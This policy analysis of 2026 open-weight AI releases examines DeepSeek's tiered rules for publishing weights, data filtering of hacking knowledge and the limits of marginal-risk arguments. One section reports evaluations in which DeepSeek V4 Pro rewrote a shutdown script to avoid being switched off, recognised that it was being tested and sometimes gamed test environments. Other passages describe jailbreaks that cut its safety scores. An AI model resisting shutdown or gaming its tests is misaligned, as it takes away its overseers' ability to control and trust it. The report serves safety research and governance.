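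Biological weapons depend on particular facts, such as which strain, protocol and conditions to use. Most of those facts have no use in ordinary work, so a developer can remove the documents that contain them and lose little else. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill. To find a flaw, a model has to work out what a program will do with input that its author did not expect, which is also how it finds ordinary bugs. To build an exploit, it writes code, runs it, reads the error and tries again, which every coding model practises constantly.

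K3.1 Pro's scores fit that explanation. Even with the security material removed, its exploit score was 47.7 percentage points higher than K3's. Its general command-line skill rose just as sharply. In Artificial Analysis results reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the model went from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but gained only a few points on academic questions. GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown in the same way.

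Another possible explanation is that the filter missed a lot. Security material turns up in bug reports, discussions of software updates and code comments, and a classifier that looks for obvious attack tutorials would leave most of it in. The exploit score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A better filter could fix the problem only if the second explanation is right. Moonshot could settle the question by publishing how much data it removed and how it identified that data.

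The structure of a hacking task also helps the model. Moonshot's test provides the source code and a hint, so the model already has most of the facts it needs. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered biology data could use information supplied in this way, and attackers targeting real open-source software would have the source code too.

Restoring the ability is probably easier as well. Someone retraining a model to hack can use public exercises, and a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, which gives reinforcement learning the feedback it needs. Laboratory work has no such automatic check, because finding out whether a procedure works means carrying it out. The main obstacle with K3.1 Pro is its size. It uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026),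 and retraining such a model takes far more hardware than most criminals have, though a well-funded group could still manage it.

A stricter filter would also weaken Moonshot's argument about defenders. Someone auditing old code has to know which flaws matter, and the surest way to find out is to build an exploit. Completely removing the model's ability to build exploits would have made it safer to publish but less useful for Moonshot's stated purpose.

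### What outsiders measured, and what the filter was worth

Artificial Analysis tested the hosted model at launch, before the weights were released. On its Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro scored 64%, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for a recent version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. On a version of the CyberGym test that covers the whole process, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, up from 58% for K3, which leaves almost no room to measure a stronger model. Moonshot's own test, by contrast, had put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model. Whether the filter kept Moonshot from advancing what open-weight models can do therefore depends on the test used, though the independent results suggest it did not.

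The result from AISI, the British institute, is more serious. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests in December on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, although neither completed the institute's hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag behind closed models was still within the institute's July estimate of four to seven months.

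Moonshot can fairly say that this shows it kept its promise. K3.1 Pro did not extend the frontier, since Anthropic had stronger models by then. But Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, while anyone with enough hardware can run the comparable Kimi model. Less than five months earlier, the same institute had found that K3 got about halfway through an easier network.

Moonshot's work still has considerable merit. It trained an unfiltered version for comparison and published both scores, even though they showed that the filter removed little of the model's ability. Maier rightly calls such a comparison rare. Most people who misuse a model will not retrain it, so even a modest loss of ability affects nearly all of them. Later developers could also copy the filter at little cost, and it could work much better if applied from the beginning of training. Nobody outside Moonshot has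 tested the unfiltered version, which might have completed the network that the released version could not.

The filter still does not justify release on its own. An inability argument requires a low score after the precaution, and 81.0% is high. Moonshot's remaining argument was the comparison with closed models, which it could also have made about the unfiltered version if that version trailed them too. For a biological threat, where the dangerous knowledge is narrower and harder to restore, the same method could support an inability argument. A developer relying on it would have to filter the training data from the start, show scores near chance, and report how much retraining it took to raise them again.

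## DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek's written rules for publishing weights

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests. A year later, it had paid an outside organisation to look for dangerous capabilities in its flagship model, V4 Pro, and had published rules for deciding which weights the public may download. The rules use both arguments other developers had relied on: that a release adds little to existing open models, and that a model stays below a fixed level of danger.

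DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026 and launched the finished V4 Pro (also called V4 Pro 0813) on 13 August, the day before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. In its launch note, DeepSeek (2026) advertised better performance as an agent, new prices, and access through its app, website and API, but did not mention safety.

Early outside results on V4's hacking ability were mixed. DeepSeek's own report made the April version look competitive with leading American models, but NIST's CAISI found that it did worse on several tests missing from that report, including a cyber test. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it had not picked them to make V4 look bad. The August version seemed stronger in this area. it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes middling general benchmark results but impressive detection of security flaws. Fireworks AI, which hosts the model, reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro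 is Redefining Security Agent Economics* that V4 Pro refused none of 840 security tasks and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model in the test. Fireworks earns money when people use V4 Pro, so the cost comparison is partly an advertisement.

### An assessment that DeepSeek paid for but did not control

DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of V4 Pro 0813 from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write Z.AI's framework, which published it in late November. According to the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests and could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee was fixed in advance. These are better terms than METR had when it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, since OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. But DeepSeek still chose its assessor, and a consultancy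 may hope for repeat business.

Concordia covered five areas: cyberattack, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report. Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 how it tends to behave, and seven how well its safeguards resist attack. Concordia compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, two open-weight rivals (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol.

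The assessment came about 15 weeks after the launch. DeepSeek's launch note gives no date for the weights, but in the week of the assessment, Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, described V4 Pro as a model anyone could download and change. The assessment therefore seems to have come after the weights were public, too late to affect the decision to publish them. By contrast, Stan mentions that in the same month the Chinese company Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release.

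### Less capable than its rivals, and easy to misuse

Concordia's main conclusion favours DeepSeek. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open-weight models. An attacker who could already download the stronger open-weight models would gain little from V4 Pro, at least in ability.

The individual findings are less comforting. The model can help people find and exploit flaws, which lowers the skill needed for a cyberattack, though it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Le Monde Informatique adds that it struggled with complex attacks that require many steps.

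In biology, V4 Pro beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia thought it might lower the knowledge barrier for laboratory troubleshooting and for interpreting DNA and protein sequences. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that even a fine-tuned gpt-oss was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. The two organisations' tests may not be comparable, but Concordia's finding makes it harder to make the same argument about V4 Pro. Concordia also pointed out that its finding doesn't show the model could help with every stage of making a biological weapon.

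The results for chemistry and manipulation were less concerning. V4 Pro had substantial chemistry knowledge but did not score highest in the comparison on advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. It was also less likely than that version to try to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly more likely than the other models.

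Concordia ran its tests both with and without *guardrails*, here meaning protections outside the model such as the filters on a hosted service. When testers used jailbreaks and adapted them to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved the scores under attack by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. If these figures use the same scale, then in the area where guardrails helped least they recovered less than half of the loss:

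18.2 ÷ 40 ≈ 46% at most

DeepSeek had reported a much larger effect for R1's external controls. Stan notes that the safety group FAR.AI had called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

Concordia tested the model through an API, so even in the tests without guardrails it could not remove the model's refusals or train it further. The assessment therefore did not cover the most dangerous version of the model. This is its most important omission for an open-weight model, and it means the assessment falls short of what Concordia recommends in its own framework with Z.AI.

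### Shutdown scripts and recognised tests

The result that attracted the most attention concerned loss of control. Testers put V4 Pro in situations where a script was about to shut it down. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

Concordia also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. A model that edits a script is a nuisance to its operator, but it would need those further abilities to escape human control. The 40% figure is therefore evidence that V4 Pro has a bad tendency, not that it could cause a catastrophe. The tendency would matter more in a later, more capable model.

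Neither percentage is very reliable, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Concordia saw this on two standard tests, including the one for resistance to shutdown, and advised caution in interpreting the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, in which case 40% is too low. It might also treat the scenario as a puzzle in which keeping itself running is the expected solution, in which case 40% is too high. More runs of the same test would not show whether the figure is too low or too high.

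The assessors also found that V4 Pro sometimes tried to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which could distort its scores. Concordia found few cases of an exact shortcut. Such cheating would usually make a model look more capable than it is, so it does not undermine the conclusion that V4 Pro trails its rivals. Deliberate underperformance or an unsuitable test setup could undermine that conclusion. An unsuitable setup had nearly misled Japan's testers about GLM-5.3. Concordia checked its logs for refusals, which can also lower a score.

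### The rules of December 2026

On 3 December, about a week after the assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy in the Transparency Center on its website. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a Chinese news item that reproduces parts of the text, describes the policy as an internal framework for identifying, measuring and reducing such risks throughout a model's life. The policy covers the same risks as Concordia's assessment but groups them into four areas, because it combines chemical and biological risks.

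DeepSeek now approves the release of weights separately from access through its website and API, so a model it considers safe to host does not automatically qualify for download. In each risk area, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model available and the leading closed models, then assigns a tier of L1, L2 or L3. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek sets the tier area by area and not from an overall ranking. Separate assessments make sense for a model like V4 Pro 0813, which was unremarkable on general benchmarks but good at finding security flaws.

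| Tier in a risk area | Ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
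| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, release another version of the model instead, or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

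In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish, whatever its tier, must be tested in all four areas without the hosted service's filters. DeepSeek reported such tests for R1 only after releasing it.

The policy would be considerably stronger if it also required the kind of fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran and Meta has since committed to. ChinaTechNews lists no such test among the conditions for any tier.

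DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so. According to 刘, DeepSeek treats risk as depending on a model's abilities, its tendencies, the resources it can use and where it runs. The distinction is useful for assessing loss of control, since V4 Pro's attempts to avoid shutdown were a tendency. It is less useful for ruling out misuse, since users can retrain published weights.

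### Placing V4 Pro 0813 in a tier

DeepSeek launched V4 Pro 0813 before its policy existed, but Concordia's findings can be used to estimate how the rules would have applied to the model. The estimate below is an inference, not a rating by DeepSeek or Concordia.

Concordia found the model below the open-weight state of the art in all five of its areas. DeepSeek combines biology and chemistry, which makes four areas, and V4 Pro is L1 in each. At that level, DeepSeek could have published the weights after its ordinary assessment, including the tests without guardrails, and would not have needed the ethics committee's approval. The shutdown result would not have changed these requirements, because the tiers depend on ability, but a worried evaluator could have raised it in the ordinary assessment.

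The answer is less certain for the day of the launch. Z.AI did not publish GLM-5.3's weights until around the end of August, so on 13 August the strongest open-weight model for hacking was probably Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 was far better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, so Concordia's overall conclusion that V4 Pro trailed the best open model would hold even if V4 Pro had equalled or beaten Kimi K3. In that case, V4 Pro would have been L2 for cyberattack in mid-August and L1 by early September without any change to the model. Whether DeepSeek needed a red-line analysis and a committee vote would then have depended on when Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights.

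By November, V4 Pro's tier placement was less likely to be wrong, because Moonshot had published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Only a large underestimate of V4 Pro's hacking ability would then have put it in the wrong tier.

### Relative tiers and an absolute red line

The boundary between L1 and L2 depends on a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing open-weight models. Under the new rules, DeepSeek can no longer call a model low-risk just because a competitor's hosted model is more capable.

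The boundary between L2 and L3 is also relative, but its purpose is different. Once DeepSeek catches up with the best closed models in some area, it can no longer rely on warnings from developers ahead of it, so it is reasonable to demand more evidence.

The red line, by contrast, is absolute. For an L3 model, DeepSeek has to show:

safety margin = risk at the red line − estimated remaining risk > 0

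This is less exact than it looks, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. Both quantities on the right are therefore opinions, as is the decision about how large a margin is enough. The estimate of remaining risk also depends on which protections DeepSeek counts. For published weights, it should give almost no credit to trained refusals and, given Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro, only cautious credit to filtered training data.

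The absolute test does not apply to the lowest tier, L1, which leaves a gap. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and so not far behind Claude Mythos 5. It would be L1 because a stronger model is already free to download, so DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis. One defence is that blocking it would protect nobody, which is most convincing when the two models are equally cheap and easy to run. But the tiers are based on ability, and V4 Pro's main advantage in the Fireworks test was its cost.

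The middle tier, L2, covers the gap between the best open model and the best closed ones, so it could also disappear if open models catch up in hacking. A model just below that level would then be L1 and one just above it L3, and a trivial difference in test scores would move a release from the lightest conditions to the strictest. Where L3 begins depends on which closed models count as the frontier. ChinaTechNews describes the reference as leading closed models available through an API, which may exclude models reserved for vetted users, such as Mythos 5. Excluding them is the more cautious reading, because DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner.

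The American think tank CNAS (2026) had argued in June that policymakers should look at what Chinese AI systems can do rather than judge them mainly by how far behind they are. It thought the systems could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. CNAS was also concerned about Communist Party ideology and dependence on Chinese technology, which DeepSeek's tiers do not address. But its basic objection applies to L1, where a model's distance from its rivals largely determines whether its weights can be published.

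### Who decides, and what outsiders will see

An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy and must approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says its members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. Several of these teams have an interest in releasing models. DeepSeek partly offsets this by keeping the staff who evaluate a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release, but permanent outside members would have been a stronger protection.

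DeepSeek has promised that the model card of each future release will state the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. This improves on V3.2, and readers can easily check whether DeepSeek keeps the promise. The statement may not be very informative, however, because DeepSeek has to record the safety margin of an L3 model internally but has not committed to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders cannot check that margin, just as they cannot check OpenAI's private thresholds for gpt-oss, so they cannot tell how cautious a release was.

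The first reactions, within days of publication, were cautious. 刘 doubted whether companies would strictly enforce their own commitments, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. ChinaTechNews called the policy China's first of its kind specifically for open-weight releases, although Z.AI and Concordia had written a framework for such models in the same year. ChinaTechNews also warned that users abroad might be able to use DeepSeek's best future models only through the API, and that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act might still have to test downloaded models themselves.

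DeepSeek presents the policy as a way to keep publishing weights. It argues that open models speed up research and innovation, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and help defenders, who can run them locally and build safety tools on them. DeepSeek intends to weigh these benefits against the risk of misuse. For an L3 model, it should weigh them only after establishing the safety margin, since otherwise a large enough benefit could excuse crossing the red line.

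### How far Beijing will tolerate open weights

The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, but so far it has mostly encouraged publication. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Stanford researcher Webster (2026) sees an unresolved tension between these goals rather than an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. He argues that the government evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, since all three came out.

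The Chinese government tolerates open models partly because they spread Chinese technology abroad and attract investment. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open models let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them, and let banks, ministries and the military run AI offline on confidential data. An engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights adds little to the threat China faces, because few people have the computing power to threaten it with the largest models, and the United States, which does, already has better ones. That argument concerns China's own security, and is less persuasive for a hospital or small company elsewhere, which a modestly funded criminal group could attack with rented chips.

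Webster thought that a serious cyberattack, or a demonstration that AI could help create a pathogen, might change the government's mind. On 17 August he asked whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. About two weeks later, officials did not stop Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3, which was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. But in October the government proposed the export controls that may have influenced Moonshot. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, took the proposal as a sign that Beijing wanted to make clear that it could cut off open models, but was not doing so.

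China may later adopt formal rules on weights. Cheung and Wang report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI by July to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Several legal scholars favour tiered rules, though none of their proposals had become law by August. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested simple registration for basic open-source technology, security reviews and export controls for frontier technology, and a general ban on opening core technology that affects national security. Chen's tiers broadly resemble DeepSeek's, but the strictest depends on the technology's importance to the state rather than on how it compares with other models.

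Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose parameters could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the list would cover V4 Pro 0813, which Concordia found can help people find such vulnerabilities. DeepSeek's own rules would probably place the model in the lowest tier.

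## How well comparison with existing models holds up across the cases

Developers who defend an open release by comparing the model with what is already available have rarely chosen the same baseline. Meta compared its model with web search, OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared theirs with models that anyone could download, and Moonshot compared its model with hosted models whose providers can monitor their users.

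| Release | Compared with | Evidence | Absolute risk argued too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Web search; rival models on some tests | Two studies with human participants; automated tests | Partly, for hacking |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Other models' unsafe-answer rates | Refusal tests, published after the weights | No |
| gpt-oss | Three open-weight models and OpenAI's o3 | Tests of a version fine-tuned for harm | Yes, against the High threshold |
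| Inkling | Unnamed open-weight models | Internal tests without published scores | No fixed limit given |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosted and open models, but not as a safety argument | Hacking benchmarks | No |
| Muse Spark Open | Nothing | Tests against Meta's own thresholds | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hosted models public for at least three months | A private test of exploit development | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The best open-weight and hosted models | An outside assessment, apparently after release | Partly, in the assessment |

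Alibaba is not among the cases because its most detailed safety claims were about Qwen4-Max, whose weights it kept private. Of the developers included, only OpenAI made full arguments about both marginal and absolute risk.

For an attacker who wants a private copy, the relevant baseline is the best open-weight model available at the time. Against that baseline, Inkling added little, and so did V4 Pro once GLM-5.3 was out. gpt-oss added little in biology. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 added a good deal to what hackers could download, and Kimi K3.1 Pro probably did too. Applied strictly, the marginal-risk argument would therefore have counted against three of the most capable releases of 2026, but none of their developers applied it in that form.

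### The baseline can decide the answer

In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 built about half as many working attacks in two hours as the hosted GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost three times as many as the open-weight Kimi K3. A person with a search engine and no security training would presumably have built none. The same result can therefore make GLM-5.3 look well behind, well ahead or capable of something entirely new, depending on the comparison.

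*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, lists human performance, a company's own previous model, and the state of the world in some earlier year as alternative baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, their safety policies do not consistently specify which one they use. A reader who sees "no significant uplift" may therefore not know whether the model was compared with a library or with last month's best model.

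The best reply is that the baseline should follow from the decision the developer faces, so the choice is not arbitrary. A developer considering an open release can usually host the model instead. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a marginal analysis can use hosting as its baseline, provided the developer examines how well a hosted model's safeguards work rather than assuming that they do. The developer then asks what a particular attacker could do if the model stayed on the company's servers.

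On this view, a rival's hosted model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past its protections. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which they treated as an upper limit on what someone might get from the real o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into parts that look innocent. Using that limit as the baseline assumes that attackers can get past all of o3's refusals. In Anthropic's later tests, however, the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards never got past the protected Claude models. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with hosted models would therefore need to be given much less weight, and less still for models that only vetted organisations can use.

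### When the baseline is itself dangerous

A comparison can show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, but the old one may already be dangerous. Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). If that is right, another company could release a slightly weaker model and truthfully report that it did not add to the hacking capabilities already available in open-weight models.

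In biology, the baseline was already high in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the best models scored within five percentage points of the estimated expert level, and leading open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss. The same models were clearly worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so these results don't show that they were dangerous. But with a baseline this high, "comparable to existing open models" was a weaker assurance than it sounds.

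Often nobody knows how dangerous the baseline model is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against weapons misuse, and that the updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The report acknowledges that those benchmarks are not equivalent to Anthropic's weapons tests, so R1 may have been harmless. But DeepSeek had not published any test that would show this, and within three months OpenAI was using that version of R1 as a baseline for gpt-oss.

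A defender of marginal risk can answer that the argument only requires the baseline model to be available, not safe. Developers can also fix the problem of an untested baseline. Williams and colleagues explain that a company relying on a competitor's model has to show that the model is as capable as its own, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not raise the total risk. The first two are very hard to establish from outside if the competitor's model is hosted, but much easier if it is open-weight, because the company can download and test it and already knows that users can remove its refusals. OpenAI tested competing open-weight models, but did not fine-tune them for harm.

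A baseline that turns out to be dangerous is harder to deal with. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This protects passengers because existing trains are acceptably safe. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

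The aviation comparison is only partly fair to AI developers. A second unsafe airline kills additional passengers, while a second copy of a bomb-making manual may not help anyone who already has the first. The marginal argument works for misuse to the extent that models are substitutes like these manuals. It works badly for accidents, since the harm from a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice grows with the number of people who use it. It works even worse for loss of control. Williams and colleagues observe that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the chance. Concordia AI's finding that V4 Pro trailed its rivals is therefore more reassuring about hacking than about the model's tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts.

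### When every developer can cite the others

Other companies will keep releasing models even if a given developer withholds its own. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, the developer can argue that its release brings the danger forward by only a few weeks, and the rival can make the same argument about its own release.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised this difficulty early. It was unclear, the paper noted, whether estimates should include the risk from systems that competitors are expected to build. If they did, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the complaint more bluntly, calling the idea an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The post is about AI development in general, but an example from its comments, of three developers who are each independently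 80% likely to cause a disaster, shows how the arithmetic can go wrong:

risk with all three = 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

risk if one of them stops = 1 − 0.2² = 96.0%

Each developer can correctly say that its marginal contribution is 3.2 percentage points. The three contributions add up to 9.6 points, so almost 90 points of the risk are not counted by any developer. Real chances of catastrophe from a single open-weight model are surely far lower than in this example, and at low probabilities the gap would nearly disappear if the risks were independent, but misuse risks aren't. When several models would each let the same attacker succeed, withholding any one of them would not prevent the attack, so every developer's marginal risk can be zero.

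Some courts have rejected this reasoning. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had taken precautions, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A small marginal contribution therefore does not always rule out responsibility, although whether this would extend to AI developers is unsettled.

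Companies have written the same logic into their safety policies for hosted models. In the versions that Williams and colleagues reviewed in October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI could do so only if it rigorously confirmed the situation, judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, announced the change, and stayed "more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition would be very difficult to meet by publishing weights, because one open-weight model could be more protective than another only by being less capable of harm or harder to retrain.

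Ignoring expected releases completely would be a mistake. If an equally capable model comes out next month, a release today causes only a month of extra exposure. But a developer who is confident that a rival will publish within weeks also loses little by holding its own weights until then, and waiting shows whether the forecast was right. V4 Pro launched in mid-August 2026, and its developer would have had to wait about two weeks for GLM-5.3 to clearly surpass it at hacking. If the rival also holds back, the forecast was wrong, and the release would have added more risk than the developer claimed.

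One company's release can also help another, as Kimi K2.5 helped Thinking Machines with Inkling. When a developer says that others will soon catch up, its own earlier releases may be helping them do so.

### How small steps reach a dangerous level

Suppose a test measures how much a model would help with some kind of attack, and serious danger begins at a score of 100. The best open-weight model scores 80. Each new release, from any company, scores 3 points more than the last, and the test has an error of 4 points either way.

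score of the nth release = 80 + 3n

sixth release = 80 + 18 = 98

seventh release = 80 + 21 = 101

Each of the seven developers compares its model with the previous best and finds a difference smaller than the measurement error. Each then honestly reports that its model does not measurably advance what people can already download. The seventh model is past the danger level, but its developer's comparison gives the same result as the first developer's.

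The cumulative change goes unnoticed because each new release is compared only with the one before it. The test is precise enough to detect the change, since comparing the seventh release with the original model would show a gap of 21 points, too large to be mistaken for noise.

A rule that allows a fixed percentage increase is worse, because each permitted step is larger than the one before. If each model may be 5% more dangerous than the last, the scores run 84, 88.2, 92.6, 97.2 and 102.1, so the fifth release passes 100. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the total risk from AI grow exponentially. It calls basing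 each open-weight release on comparison with the last "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

People who otherwise accept marginal-risk analysis share this concern. Wallace and colleagues warned in their study of gpt-oss that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or Critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements". Bengio and colleagues make the same point about releases whose individual risks appear acceptable.

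Open-weight models have recently improved at hacking faster than the model in the invented example. Between GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn, they went from getting a third of the way through a simulated company network to matching Claude Mythos 5 on harder ones. Most of the steps in between were large enough to detect, and an evaluator watching for sudden jumps would have caught several of them. This supports using marginal comparisons, as long as somebody acts on the results.

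One careless release can also relax a rule like DeepSeek's, which applies the lightest conditions, L1, to models below the strongest open-weight one. Suppose the best open model scores 98, the best hosted models score 120, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 103. The new model falls in the middle tier, where DeepSeek has to compare it with the company's red lines, and DeepSeek holds it back. Then another company publishes a model that scores 104. DeepSeek's model has not changed and is still above the danger level, but it now counts as L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the ethics committee's approval. The least cautious developer has in effect set the conditions for everyone who uses such a rule. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom" and distinguish it from the slow accumulation that they and others compare to a frog in gradually heating water.

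DeepSeek could still stop the model's release at the ordinary assessment, but it would have lost its most demanding inspection just when open-weight models had become dangerous.

A better objection to the accumulation argument is that the danger level also moves. Kapoor and colleagues say that an estimate of marginal risk should anticipate how defences will respond, including defences built with open models. If better defences raised the danger level by 3 points with each release, the seventh model would be as far from it as the first. This is at least possible for software, because people can repair flaws. In late October 2026, Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that the wave of disclosures was straining cyber first responders, and took this as a sign that the system was working. That is a fair reading, but strained responders have little capacity to deal with the next release. Vaccines,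 laboratory controls and public-health systems improve much more slowly than models do, so it would be unwise to count on the danger level rising at all for biology.

### What withholding a duplicate would achieve

The marginal argument is most persuasive when attackers can already download a model that is as capable, as cheap and as easy to modify as the one being considered for release. Keeping the new model private then prevents no harm, but it denies other people the benefits of open weights and leaves customers with one fewer supplier. Marginal analysis has had wide support for this reason. In January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged this way, and added that a release might reduce a given risk as well as increase it.

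Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions drive some people to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers with no oversight. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is evidence that some employees evade bans, but not that withholding one more set of weights would increase dangerous use, since those employees were using services that were already available. Gomes is more persuasive about the limits of acting alone, because no single country can keep capable models from spreading.

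Whether a model really is a duplicate depends on more than its test scores. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a second dangerous model would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. They wrote about companies lowering their safeguards, but the conditions apply equally to publishing weights:

- Attackers must know about the existing model. They may instead use a better-known but weaker one, so a famous company's release could reach people whom an obscure one did not.
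- They must be able to switch to it easily, which depends partly on how hard it is to run and retrain.
- The two models must not be more useful together than apart. Models with different strengths can do more in combination, and Williams and colleagues think this condition unlikely to hold.

For hacking, Inkling and V4 Pro come closest to meeting these conditions, because much stronger open models were already well known. V4 Pro's low cost per successful task casts some doubt on its case.

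Developers should measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. If a new model gives attackers nothing they could not already download, it may not give much to hospitals and researchers either, who can download the existing models too. A developer who measures risk against GLM-5.2 but describes the benefits as if no open model existed is comparing marginal risk with total benefit. The defence is strongest when a model improves on existing ones in harmless ways but not in dangerous ones, for example by handling speech or a neglected language better. Inkling's skill with audio was an improvement of this kind. The defence is much weaker for general programming skill, which helps people both repair software and attack it.

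Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers who believe in openness could sometimes help people adopt existing open models instead of releasing more powerful ones. This would provide some of the benefits of openness without raising the baseline, but it is unlikely to appeal to a company whose business depends on new models.

### Ways to repair the argument

Most proposed fixes add a criterion that does not change when a competitor publishes a model. In the invented example, these fixes would all have stopped the series of releases at about the same point.

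| Rule | First release it would block | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
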